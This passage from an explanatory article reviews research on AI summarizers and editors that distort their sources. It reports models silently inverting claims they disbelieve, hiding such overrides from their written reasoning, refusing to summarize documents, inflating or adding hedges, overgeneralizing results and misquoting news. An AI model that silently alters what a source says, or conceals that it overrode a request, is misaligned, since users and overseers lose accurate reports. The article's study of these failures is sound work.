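| Faithful report | A large study confirmed that babies sleep most safely on their stomachs. | Yes |
| Separate disclaimer | A large study confirmed that babies sleep most safely on their stomachs. (Note: this contradicts medical advice.) | Yes |
| Hedging | A study claims that babies sleep most safely on their stomachs. | No |
| Editorial label | A study falsely concluded that babies sleep most safely on their stomachs. | No |
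| Appended correction | A study confirmed that babies sleep most safely on their stomachs. However, they should sleep on their backs. | No |
| Reframing | A fictional study finds that babies sleep most safely on their stomachs. | No |
| Refusal | I can't summarize this document. | No |
| Silent inversion | A large study confirmed that babies sleep most safely on their backs. | No |

FaithRate is the share of summaries that are faithful reports or have a separate disclaimer. The main score is the difference between the two versions of the documents:

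FaithGap = FaithRate(confirming) − FaithRate(opposing)

Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, reported 99.0% of the confirming documents faithfully and 66.7% of the opposing ones, a gap of 32.3 percentage points. The gap is zero for a model that is equally faithful whether or not it believes the source.

Zahraei and colleagues tested 22 versions of models from eight families. The open models were Llama-3.1, Tulu-3 and Aya Expanse from 2024 and Gemma-3 and OLMo-3 from 2025. The others were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 from 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from February 2026. The researchers queried Claude Sonnet 4.6 in May 2026. Most of these models were therefore well behind the best available when the results appeared in October 2026.

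### Belief, size and reasoning

All 22 versions had a positive gap, ranging from 3.8 points for an 8B version of Tulu-3 trained without safety examples to 32.3 for Claude. Every model was faithful at least 94% of the time on confirming documents, so they could all do the task. The gap averaged 30.7 points on safety topics and 16.8 on facts and mathematics. It was close to zero on contested questions, which supports the explanation that models change claims they firmly disbelieve.

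The table gives the gaps for finished models, with and without a request to reason step by step before summarizing.

| Model | Gap, summary only (points) | Gap, reasoning first (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 7.2 | 12.4 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 26.1 | 40.7 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 11.6 | 12.4 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 21.0 | 21.8 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.7 | 11.2 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 13.5 | 16.6 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 14.3 | 15.6 |
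| Aya Expanse 32B | 21.1 | 29.8 |
| Tulu-3 8B | 23.2 | 22.0 |
| Tulu-3 70B | 31.4 | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.8 | 24.7 |
| GPT-4o | 20.5 | 21.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3 | 32.1 |

In every model family with two sizes, the larger finished model had the larger gap. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that larger models have firmer beliefs and are better at detecting when a document contradicts them. If so, the intermediaries best able to recognize a source's errors are also the most likely to change them.

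The gap counts a refusal the same as a silent inversion, so it doesn't measure how often the reader is misled. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Tulu-3 70B have almost the same gap, but on safety topics Claude refused to summarize 46.6% of the opposing documents and silently inverted only 1.3%, while a version of Tulu-3 70B inverted 46.9%. Readers know to open the document after a refusal but have no reason to after an inverted summary. An appended correction also counts as unfaithful, even though the reader learns both what the source claims and that the claim is wrong.

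Reasoning first widened the gap for most models, most of all Llama-3.1 70B, but narrowed it for the preference-optimized versions of Tulu-3. On safety topics, Llama-3.1 70B departed from its sources more often when it reasoned first, but more of those departures were visible in its output. Silent inversions fell from 27.5% to 14.0%, while hedges and appended corrections together rose to 47%. Without reasoning first, all failures other than silent inversion had totaled only 17%.

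Claude's gap between confirming and opposing claims barely changed, but only because it became less faithful to both. After reasoning, it faithfully reported 10.3% of the opposing claims and 42.4% of the confirming ones. It often treated the document as a parody or a thought experiment, and in its written reasoning it usually argued that the document was misinformation. GPT-4o's most common failure was to discuss the document's structure or style in its reasoning, without mentioning whether the claim was true, and then change the claim in the summary. This happened in 13.4% of cases, and checking the reasoning would not have revealed the override.

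The gap also appeared when the prompt didn't ask for a summary. Zahraei and colleagues asked models to answer a question using only what the document stated, without adding knowledge or judgment of their own, and the open models' average gap on safety topics was still 30.6 points. When they asked for the study's conclusion exactly as the document stated it, which is close to copying, most open models had their smallest gaps, but Claude's rose to 45.4 points, the largest they measured.

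### What preference training changed

Developers of Tulu-3 and OLMo-3 published versions of the models from different stages of training, so researchers can test when the gap appeared. The models went through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and then direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method of preference optimization.

The gap grew at the DPO stage in both families, from 5.0 to 11.3 points for OLMo-3 7B and from 4.2 to 31.2 for Tulu-3 70B. The table shows how Tulu-3 70B handled opposing documents on safety topics. Half of the columns are for runs with a system prompt that told the model to be a helpful assistant.

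| Output | Before DPO, with system prompt | After DPO, with system prompt | Before DPO, without | After DPO, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 90.9% | 36.3% | 90.4% | 44.0% |
| Hedging | 2.3% | 4.9% | 5.7% | 8.8% |
| Silent inversion | 6.2% | 46.9% | 3.9% | 27.2% |
| Other failures | 0.6% | 11.9% | 0.0% | 20.0% |

The model rarely hedged before DPO and hedged slightly more afterwards, so the figures don't support Zahraei and colleagues' conclusion that DPO trained away the hedges and disclaimers that would have made the changes visible. Faithful summaries were replaced mainly by silent inversions. Without the one-line system prompt, silent inversion rose to 27.2% instead of 46.9%, and 17.4% of the summaries had a visible editorial label.

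Later training on tasks with automatically checked rewards, such as mathematics, did little to close the gap. Retraining another Tulu-3 model on preference pairs that favour faithful summaries roughly halved its gap.

The cause is less clear than the timing. The researchers propose that the people or models who chose between answers had marked down faithful summaries of harmful claims. They tested this on Tulu-3's reward model, a program that scores answers during training. It scored the faithful summary higher in 97.4% of pairs on contested questions and in 78.6% on safety topics, so it still favored faithfulness where it is most needed, but less often. A second comparison, using summaries that models had actually written, found no significant preference either way on safety topics.

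Zahraei and colleagues also trained their own models from Llama-3.1 8B, with and without safety examples. Removing the examples made the summaries of safety topics 7.5 points more faithful after DPO, but reduced the overall gap only from 21.8 to 20.2 points. Most of the gap in these models therefore came from something other than safety training. The researchers also point out that they haven't separated the effect of DPO from that of the preferences it was given.

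### Telling the model to report only the source

The researchers tried the obvious remedy on fifteen of the models by adding an instruction that each report only what the document states, without adding its own knowledge, opinion or judgment about whether the claim is true.

It usually worked. Faithfulness on opposing documents rose by a median of 8.8 points. GPT-4o went from 78.6% to 96.1% and DeepSeek-V3 from 83.2% to 97.0%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose only to 75.5%.

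Zahraei and colleagues count five models that it made worse, but one of them, OLMo-3 7B after supervised fine-tuning, did not change. Tulu-3 8B at the same stage lost only 0.3 points. The larger losses were 2.1 points for Llama-3.1 8B, 5.2 for the final Tulu-3 8B and 6.6 for Gemma-3 12B.

Gemma's faithfulness on social stereotypes fell from 86.9% to 60.6% under the new instruction, which banned opinions. Under the ordinary request, Gemma often repeated a stereotype from the document and added a separate note of disagreement, which counts as faithful. Because the ban eliminated these notes, Gemma more often changed the claim itself.

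That can't be why the instruction failed for Llama-3.1 8B or Tulu-3 8B, because neither had used disclaimers in the first place. But Gemma's case does suggest that such an instruction should ask for the claim as written and allow a separate note from the model.

### Real posts

Zahraei and colleagues gave seven models 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation to see whether models also change what ordinary people write. The models were unfaithful to 37–46% of the posts when they summarized directly and to 17–42% when they reasoned first. Silent inversion almost disappeared, with 2 cases in 4,592 summaries, and most failures were hedges.

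The researchers think that the posts, which averaged 38 words, stated their claims less forcefully than the formal documents did, so the models softened the claims instead of reversing them. A softened summary is less confident than its source, which is the opposite of certainty inflation, but the reader still learns roughly what the post claimed.

The figures probably overstate how often disbelief caused the change. There were no matching posts with true claims, so nobody knows how often the models would have hedged those too. "The author claims" is a natural way to summarize any anonymous post, but the scoring counts it as unfaithful if the author stated the claim as fact.

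### Should a model repeat a dangerous falsehood?

A parent who reads that babies sleep most safely on their stomachs may act on it. If a model silently changes "stomachs" to "backs", the parent gets the right advice, so it may seem unreasonable to call the change a failure.

Zahraei and colleagues reply that the right response depends on the request. A model should give correct advice to someone who asks how a baby should sleep, but if someone asks what a document claims, the model should report what is in the document. They count a summary with a separate disclaimer as fully faithful, so the model can still point out falsehoods.

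The reply is a convincing argument against silently reversing a source's advice. Suppose a health official uses a model to summarize clinic leaflets for screening. One leaflet recommends putting babies to sleep on their stomachs, but the summary changes this to the standard advice, which is to put them on their backs. The official approves the leaflet, and parents read the dangerous version. If the summary had kept the leaflet's recommendation and added a disclaimer, the official would have learned what the leaflet recommends and that it is dangerous.

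The objection is stronger against how refusals are scored. A disclaimer can get lost when someone copies the summary, and some claims, such as ethnic slurs, do harm just by being repeated. A model that declines to repeat them is less useful for reporting a source's output, but it doesn't mislead anyone about that source. The objection doesn't require the model to hide that it intervened.

The model may also be wrong about which claims are false. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 reasoned first, it failed to report more than half of the confirming documents faithfully, even though models were expected to accept their claims. If the model had openly disclaimed a true claim instead, the reader could at least have disagreed with it.

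## When "may" becomes "is": lost expressions of doubt

A rewrite can keep every fact in its source and still lose the source's doubt, as when a radiologist's "may be pneumonia" becomes "pneumonia".

Hedges help readers find errors if the source's hedged claims are wrong more often than its unhedged ones. Suppose the radiologist is right about 95% of the findings she states flatly and 60% of those she introduces with "may be". A doctor who can see the hedges knows which findings to confirm with another test. If a paraphrase removes them, the doctor can't tell the findings with a 40% chance of being wrong from those with a 5% chance.

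Expressed certainty is how sure a text sounds, whether or not it is true. Suppose a radiologist reports that a patient may have pneumonia, and an AI's paraphrase says the patient has it. If the patient does have pneumonia, the paraphrase is true but still sounds surer than the report. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the source is right. If the radiologist is too cautious, a surer paraphrase might happen to improve her calibration, but the AI can't tell from one sentence how often her hedged findings turn out to be right.

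### Measuring expressed certainty

*Aligning Uncertainty* (Kolagar and Zarcone, 2024) was an early attempt to measure this loss. Kolagar and Zarcone had GPT-4 summarize 150 articles from an education website and a self-help blog, then mark the uncertain expressions in both the articles and the summaries. They matched each summary sentence that had such an expression to the most similar passage in its article. In 67% of cases, the passage had an expression of the same type. The summaries kept only 49% of the expressions in the matched passages.

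A summary has to leave things out, so the 49% alone isn't evidence of distortion. Per word, the summaries had nearly twice as many expressions of uncertainty as the articles. But counting them can't show whether each claim kept its own hedge.

Belem and colleagues instead compare each rewrite with its source. If c(x) is the certainty that a text x expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1, the change between an original x_o and a model's version x_M is

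δ(x_o, x_M) = c(x_M) − c(x_o)

A positive δ is certainty inflation and a negative δ is deflation. Certainty distortion is the share of rewrites in which δ isn't zero.

Nobody can measure c directly. Older classifiers, which score one text at a time, barely distinguish confident wording from very confident wording. One gave 0.997 to a finding that "suggested" something and 0.999 to a version that "strongly" supported it. Belem and colleagues therefore estimated only the difference in c between the original and the rewrite. Their LLM judge, GPT-5.4-mini, compared the two texts on a five-point scale, once in each order. If it favoured a different text in each order, they counted the pair as a tie.

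To check the judge, 129 people each rated 20 pairs from a set of 240. Agreement among them was poor, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The judge's ratings correlated with the average human rating at 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical annotator against the average of the others. The judge is therefore a reasonable guide to how a group of readers would see a change, but any one reader may well disagree with it.

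An earlier version of the judge also compared findings with variants written to sound more certain, less certain or equally certain. It detected 91 of 100 increases and 99 of 100 decreases, but reported a change in 13 of the 100 pairs meant to be equally certain, labeling 9 of them as increases. Some of the distortion in the main results may be false alarms of this kind.

### How often models changed the certainty

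The main experiment used 397 single-sentence findings from research papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them chosen for their uncertain wording. Five models paraphrased the research findings and rewrote them in the style of a New York Times journalist. They also paraphrased the radiology sentences and simplified them for patients. The table gives the percentage of rewrites that changed the certainty in either direction, and the number of increases for each decrease.

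| Model | Research, paraphrase | Research, news | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, simplified | Increases per decrease, research | Increases per decrease, radiology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
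| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Distortion of certainty ranged from 12.5% to 75.3%, and most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. On research findings, GPT-5.4-nano and Llama did each about equally often. On radiology, GPT-5.4-nano had the strongest tendency to raise certainty, while Llama was the only model that lowered it more often than it raised it.

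In one radiology paraphrase, "The cardiac silhouette appears top normal in size" became "The heart is a normal size." The new sentence is easier to read, but it drops the hedge "appears" and no longer places the heart at the upper end of the normal range.

Tentative claims changed most. Every model except GPT-5.4-nano made 50–75% of the findings in the least certain quarter sound more certain, and 20–50% of those in the most certain quarter sound less certain. Both changes make tentative and firm claims sound more alike, so readers can rely less on the wording to decide which claims to check.

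Most changes were slight. If we count only those the judge rated as clear, distortion in the news rewrites falls to between 4.3% and 15.6%, although four of the five models still inflated more often than they deflated. Belem and colleagues also didn't record whether the findings were true, so their results don't show how many errors became harder to detect.

The same judge rated 23.9% of journalists' news versions of these findings as differing in certainty from the original, compared with 44.3–75.3% of the models' news rewrites. The comparison isn't controlled, because the journalists had more context and different aims.

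Published research may also be losing hedges. *SciZoom* (2026) compared machine-learning abstracts from before and after language models came into wide use. Hedging words fell 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, while assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "outperform" hardly changed. This is consistent with authors using models to edit their abstracts, but the data don't show which authors did.

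### Repeated paraphrase

A text may pass through several intermediaries before anyone relies on it. Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output up to five times and compared every version with the original.

Most of the distortion in research findings came in the first pass, but inflation in radiology sentences kept growing over later passes. Claude Haiku 4.5 had inflated 20% of the radiology sentences after one pass and 40% after five. Deflation stayed nearly flat for all the models. The change could be gradual. For example, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" became "may be present" and then "are present".

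The radiology sentences had about three times as many uncertain expressions per word as the research findings, so there was more doubt left to lose after the first pass. Belem and colleagues offer this as a possible reason for the difference. Each pass also starts from the previous version alone, so once "may be present" has become "are present", nothing in the next model's input shows that the radiologist was unsure.

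AI systems that pass results to one another can lose signs of doubt without paraphrasing anything. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, point out that a program often has to send the next one a single search query, action or form value. A choice that narrowly beat its alternatives then looks the same as one made with confidence. A confidence score would help, but *LProp* (2026) notes that it doesn't show the next program what the alternatives were.

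### Larger and newer models

Larger models did better in some families but still often changed the certainty. On news rewriting, distortion fell from 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7% for Claude Opus 4.7, but rose slightly from 44.3% for GPT-5.4-nano to 46.1% for the full GPT-5.4. On radiology paraphrases, Opus 4.7 was hardly better than Haiku, with 27.4% compared to Haiku's 29.1%.

Some newer models add doubt that wasn't in the source. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from pre-ChatGPT computer science papers to withstand peer review. In paragraphs analysing results, the originals had 0.04 unsupported qualifications per 100 words, compared with 1.30 in GPT-6-astra's versions and 0.08 in Claude Opus 5.5's. GPT-6-astra also softened 38% of the original claims and retracted another 7.9%.

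Models added more qualifications than the authors had, but only when the request involved checking or defending the claims. No model did so when the researchers asked for polishing alone. The measures count added doubt and softened claims, so they can't show whether newer models have stopped removing hedges.

Some of the added doubt was useful. Two PhD students compared a sample of GPT-6-astra's changes with the full papers. They agreed that 18 of the changes were retractions, and none of those denied a claim that both students found well supported. A reader could reasonably treat such a retraction as a new error cue. Most of the smaller qualifications were less helpful. The students checked 60 of them, most made by GPT-6-astra, and both judged 36 redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong. Redundant hedges on sound claims make it harder to pick out the doubtful claims, and the reader can't tell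 whether a hedge came from the authors or the model.

### Asking the model to keep the doubt

Belem and colleagues added three instructions to the research tasks: preserve the meaning, don't make anything up, and preserve the degree of certainty. Together, these reduced the share of distorted paraphrases from 50.6% to 40.1% and the share of distorted news rewrites from 64.3% to 41.9%.

Only the instruction about certainty corrected the tendency to overstate it. With all three instructions, 19.4% of paraphrases expressed more certainty than their source, and about as many expressed less. The average certainty therefore hardly changed, but about 40% of the paraphrases were still distorted.

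An intermediary that adds as many hedges as it removes can still make hedging a less reliable sign of error. Suppose a source makes 1,000 claims, of which 100 are wrong, and hedges 60 of the wrong ones and 90 of the right ones. An intermediary then picks claims at random, removing the hedge from 50 of these 150 and adding one to 50 of the other 850. The text still has 150 hedges, but only about 42 of them are on wrong claims. For a reader who checks every hedged claim, sensitivity (d′) in telling wrong claims from right ones falls from 1.53 to 0.98.

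Some of the remaining 40% may be false alarms by the judge. But Belem and colleagues conclude that a general instruction isn't enough, and suggest comparing each rewrite with its source and rejecting any that change how certain the source's claims are.

The wording of the request can also make this problem worse. In a small test with invented data, *Paper Pilot* (2026) asked two models to make carefully hedged paragraphs "more polished and compelling for a top-tier journal." All 45 revisions added unsupported numbers or promotional words, or removed hedges. Checking the revisions against the data reduced the share with any of these faults to 60–63%.

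### Summaries that claim too much

A summary can keep the word "suggests" and still overstate a result by widening its scope. A trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide found that a weekly dose controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. A doctor can use details like "26 weeks" and "than a placebo" to see where the conclusion might fail, for example in longer treatment or against another drug.

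Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three changes: dropping a limit on who or what a result applies to, changing the past tense to the present, and turning a description into a recommendation. They called a conclusion generalized if it had any of these broader forms.

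They also tried three requests: one asked only for a summary, one told the model to work step by step, and one told it not to introduce inaccuracies. The table gives the share of summaries of 100 medical abstracts that had a generalized conclusion. Only 20% of the original abstracts had one.

| Model | Simple request | Step by step | Asked for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 37% | 46% |
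| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made the summaries worse for every model in the table except Claude. Across all the abstracts, it raised the odds of a generalized conclusion by a factor of 1.90 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may make them more likely, just as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they didn't test this.

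A simpler possibility is that the request didn't mention the problem. A model can avoid false statements and still drop "over 26 weeks". Belem and colleagues' instruction specified the property they wanted to keep, and it helped. Their instruction against making things up didn't make the results worse, so the effect that Peters and Chin-Yee found in models from 2023 to early 2025 may not extend to other wordings or to newer models.

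Human experts did better. Peters and Chin-Yee compared three models' summaries of 100 medical articles with those specialists had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors and researchers. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models. For example, if 20% of the experts' summaries had generalized, about 55% of the models' summaries would have.

Not all of these changes mislead readers. Peters and Chin-Yee scored "was associated with" and "is associated with" as different, and they didn't judge whether the broader claims were justified. Their results show that the models departed from the original wording in a consistent direction, but not how often a reader would be wrong as a result.

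### Why models remove doubt

**Random word choice** doesn't explain the inflation. Language models normally choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. When Belem and colleagues set it to zero, so that the models always took the most probable word, distortion rose by 9–20%, and most of the increase was inflation. Peters and Chin-Yee found the opposite effect on scope, with the odds of a generalized conclusion 76% lower at a temperature of zero than at 0.7. The two studies used different models and measured different things, so a low temperature isn't a dependable remedy for both problems.

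Compression is part of the cause. Hedges take up space, and Belem and colleagues found that shorter rewrites were more likely to inflate certainty. But several models still inflated certainty in about 45–55% of the news rewrites that were within one word of the original's length.

The habits of news writing probably explain some of the extra distortion in news rewrites, where Claude and Gemini often used phrases such as "Scientists have discovered". They can't be the whole explanation, because the models also overstated claims in plain paraphrases and radiology sentences. Radiologists conventionally hedge, so a model that merely imitated them would have kept the expressions of doubt.

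The models' prior beliefs seem to matter little here. Belem and colleagues asked the models whether they agreed with each research finding and found a correlation of about −0.1 between the answers and the changes in certainty. This rules out a strong link for ordinary research findings. It doesn't contradict the evidence that models override claims they firmly disbelieve, because few published findings are that implausible to them. The radiology results also count against belief as the main cause, because a model has no prior opinion about a particular patient's lungs.

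Preference training is a plausible but untested cause of lost hedges. Belem and colleagues cite earlier research in which models came to favour confident wording after training on human preferences, and the reward models used in such training penalized expressions of uncertainty, but that research covered question answering rather than rewriting. The closest comparison is Zahraei and colleagues' test of Tulu-3 70B, which hedged slightly more in its summaries after preference optimization. But the model added those hedges to claims it disbelieved, so they don't show whether it kept hedges already in the source text.

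The effect of such training would also depend on who chooses the preferred answers. Liao and colleagues had a model delete only the unsupported qualifications from 144 rewrites, and two AI reviewers then scored the trimmed versions 0.82 points lower on a ten-point scale. A model trained on those reviewers' preferences would probably learn to add hedges even where the source expressed no doubt.

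## What summaries and edits leave out or make up

Besides dropping hedges, summaries and edits can change which claims the reader sees. They can introduce errors by adding claims the source doesn't support. They can also hide the source's own errors by leaving out the contradiction, exception or failed step that would have exposed them.

Suppose an engineer's report on a fire alarm has four sentences: "We tested the alarm in 40 rooms. It sounded in 38. It stayed silent in both rooms with steel doors. It is suitable for every room in the building." The last sentence is wrong, and the third shows why. Here are two possible summaries.

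| Failure | Summary | Result of checking each statement against the report |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | The alarm stayed silent in both rooms with steel doors. The fire service has approved it. | The check flags the approval, which isn't in the report. |
| Omission | The engineer tested the alarm in 40 rooms and considers it suitable for every room. | The check finds nothing wrong. |

The second summary passes because both of its statements are in the report. The check only compares the summary's sentences with the report, so it doesn't detect that the summary leaves out the steel doors.

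A check in the other direction would look for each of the report's sentences in the summary. It would catch the missing sentence about steel doors, but it would also flag everything a summary is supposed to leave out. A useful check has to identify the missing sentences that would make a reader doubt a claim still in the summary. That requires understanding the subject, because nothing in the wording marks the sentence about steel doors as more important than the others.

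### Human and model summaries

Research on summarization has paid more attention to what summaries make up than to what they leave out. In an influential 2020 study of what they called hallucination, Joshua Maynez and colleagues distinguished summaries that garble information in the source from those that add information from elsewhere.

Models have become much more fluent since then, but people still write more faithful summaries, according to Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues' *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026). They tested five leading models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on Chinese novels, research papers, news stories, recorded scientific talks and European Union laws. For each of 1,820 documents, three crowd workers read one human summary and five model summaries in random order, without knowing who or what had written them. They rated each summary from 1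 to 5 on four qualities, then ranked all six.

The workers ranked the human summary above a given model's in 66–90% of comparisons. The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, while GPT-5.4 and Claude scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher on coherence. The human summaries were also shorter relative to their sources, so the amount of text a summary leaves out is a poor guide to how much information a reader loses.

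Of these ratings, low informativeness comes closest to measuring omission. But a summary of the alarm report could be highly informative about the tests and still leave out the steel doors.

Liu and colleagues also ran four automatic fact-checkers, which scored the human summaries higher by an average of 0.04 to 0.13. All four split a summary into single claims and check each one against outside sources, so they would miss the omission in the alarm example. When the task was to retell research papers as news, the human summaries scored below the models' average when checked only against the paper. Their scores recovered once the checkers could use outside knowledge, because people had more often added true background information. An addition that isn't in the source can therefore be helpful.

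In a smaller test with 120 documents, the researchers tried different ways of prompting the models. In one, each model reread the source and its own draft, looked for inaccuracies, unjustified statements and missing key claims, then revised its summary. The table shows how often raters preferred the human summary on each quality, so lower numbers are better for the models.

| Request to the models | Informativeness | Faithfulness | Coherence | Conciseness |
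|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence request | 75% | 74% | 50% | 53% |
| Detailed instructions | 71% | 68% | 42% | 49% |
| Detailed, listing the main claims first | 66% | 65% | 42% | 54% |
| Detailed, followed by self-revision | 69% | 64% | 44% | 56% |

Self-revision made the models slightly more competitive on faithfulness. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models dropped content they judged uncertain, which sometimes reduced coverage. They didn't count what the models dropped, and the other ratings give the idea little support. The revised summaries did slightly better on informativeness and worse on conciseness, but cutting content would normally make a summary less informative and more concise. With 120 documents, differences of a few points could also be due to chance.

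If models do revise this way, faithfulness scores could rise while errors become harder to detect. A passage that a model treats as doubtful may be one where the source contradicts itself or is wrong. If the model deletes it, a checker has fewer statements to mark as unfaithful, but the reader never learns there was a problem.

Choosing a prompting method for summary quality can also make summaries less faithful. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025) compared several methods and found that those whose summaries were closer to a reference summary tended to score lower on faithfulness, with a correlation of −0.685. Both scores were computed automatically, and the reported p-value of 0.014 implies only about a dozen data points.

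### Edits that change the argument

An editor asked to fix the grammar should leave the argument alone. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models do this, using essays about self-driving cars by 86 university students. The students wrote the essays in 2021, before ChatGPT, and revised them using an expert's feedback on the first draft. The researchers gave three models the same drafts and feedback, with instructions ranging from general revision to correcting only the grammar.

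One student argued that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready" for the cars. Claude Haiku's grammar edit dropped "perhaps" and changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which is nearly the reverse. It kept the conclusion that America isn't ready, which the new reason doesn't support.

In another essay, the student listed four objections to self-driving cars, including lost profits in other industries and situations that the technology can't handle. In a general revision, GPT-5-mini reduced the list to a remark that the technology is imperfect and needs development and regulation. The edit kept the student's conclusion that the benefits were greater, but removed the specific objections that a reader could have used to question it.

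These edits are examples of editorial smoothing, in which a text becomes more fluent and uniform but loses details that didn't fit. Abdulhai and colleagues measured how much the essays changed overall by comparing how often each word appeared before and after editing. On their scale, 0 means identical word use and 1 means no words in common. The students' own revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. General revisions by Claude Haiku, which changed the essays least of the three models, averaged 0.476.

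The researchers write that models frequently changed a student's conclusion even when asked for minimal or grammar edits, but they support this with examples and measures of overall similarity rather than a count of altered claims. The expert feedback also makes the grammar edits harder to interpret, because it often concerned content, and a model that changed a claim may have been trying to follow it. But feedback can't explain all the changes, since the models changed the emotional tone of the essays even more without it.

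In a separate trial, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use GPT-4o-mini. Those who relied on it heavily were 68.9% more likely to take a neutral position than those without access. The researchers assigned access at random, but participants decided how much to use the model, so people without strong opinions may have used it more. The heavy users felt that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with them as the other writers were with theirs. An author's approval is therefore weak evidence that an edit kept the author's meaning.

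Smoothing can also change the overall tone of a text. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had models summarize product reviews and interviews, then used GPT-4o-mini to label the sentiment of each original and its summary. The label changed in 21.86% of cases for the models in the original study, which included GPT-3.5 Turbo and small versions of Llama 3. For two newer models added later, the label changed more often on Amazon reviews (26.5% for Gemma 3 27B and 27.8% for Qwen3-4B) and on interviews (more than 40% for both).

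Such a change may well come from an omission. If a review praises a camera but complains that the battery died after a week, a summary that leaves out the battery can become positive. However, a peer reviewer of the study objected that many texts mix praise and criticism, while the method gives each text a single label. A small change in emphasis could change a mixed review's label, so the figures don't measure how often a complaint disappeared. They also don't measure whether the summaries made people more willing to buy. The submitted paper had no human participants, though the authors mentioned a pilot study of decision making in their reply to reviewers.

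A complaint's position in a review may also affect whether the summary includes it. For the two newer models, 20–24% of the summaries of Amazon reviews were noticeably closer in content to the beginning of the source than to the middle. The authors regard this as a bias because they consider every part of a review relevant. The area chair, who oversaw the peer review, rejected the same argument for interviews, reasoning that there would be no point in summarizing a text whose parts were all equally important.

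### Answers about the news

AI assistants that answer questions about current events are intermediaries between news organizations and the public. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, organized an audit of these answers, published as the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, asking them to use each broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers.

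They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and included claims the cited article didn't support and answers with no source. Another 20% of answers had significant problems with accuracy, and 14% lacked context a non-expert would need. An answer could have more than one kind of problem. Gemini did far worse than the others, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of its sourcing.

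Sourcing problems also make other errors harder to detect, because a reader who suspects a mistake needs a working source to check it. Missing context is the category closest to omission, and it may be undercounted because a false sentence is easier to spot than a missing one.

Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with those quotations. The BBC had quoted a union leader as saying that her members couldn't afford "savage pay cuts" of up to £8,000 "with no mitigation". Perplexity changed this to "drastic pay reductions" of the same amount "without any compensation", and kept the quotation marks. The new version is a reasonable paraphrase, but readers expect quotation marks to contain the speaker's exact words, so few would think of checking.

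Some wrong answers contained a detail that could alert readers to the error. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each answered at least one broadcaster that Francis was the pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot's answer also gave the date of his death, so a reader could see that something was wrong. The other two answers, as printed in the audit, did not contradict themselves. If an editor had deleted the date to tidy Copilot's answer, it would have become as misleading as the others.

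The BBC had run an earlier test in December 2024, so its own results give a rough idea of the trend. Significant problems appeared in 51% of the 362 answers in the first round and 37% of the 237 in the second, though some of the assistants in the first round were paid versions. Refusals, which at least warn the reader, also fell, from 3% in the first BBC round to 0.5% in the whole international study.

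The assistants in the audit are now well over a year old, but the EBU was still citing the 2025 results in July 2026 when it called for rules on AI and news (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, later tested chatbots on 22 factual and civic questions (*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*). Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the main falsehoods associated with the more sensitive topics. But where rules differ between the four nations of the United Kingdom, several models gave one nation's rules as if they applied everywhere, so an answer that is correct for England can mislead a reader in Scotland.

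### Summaries of a model's reasoning

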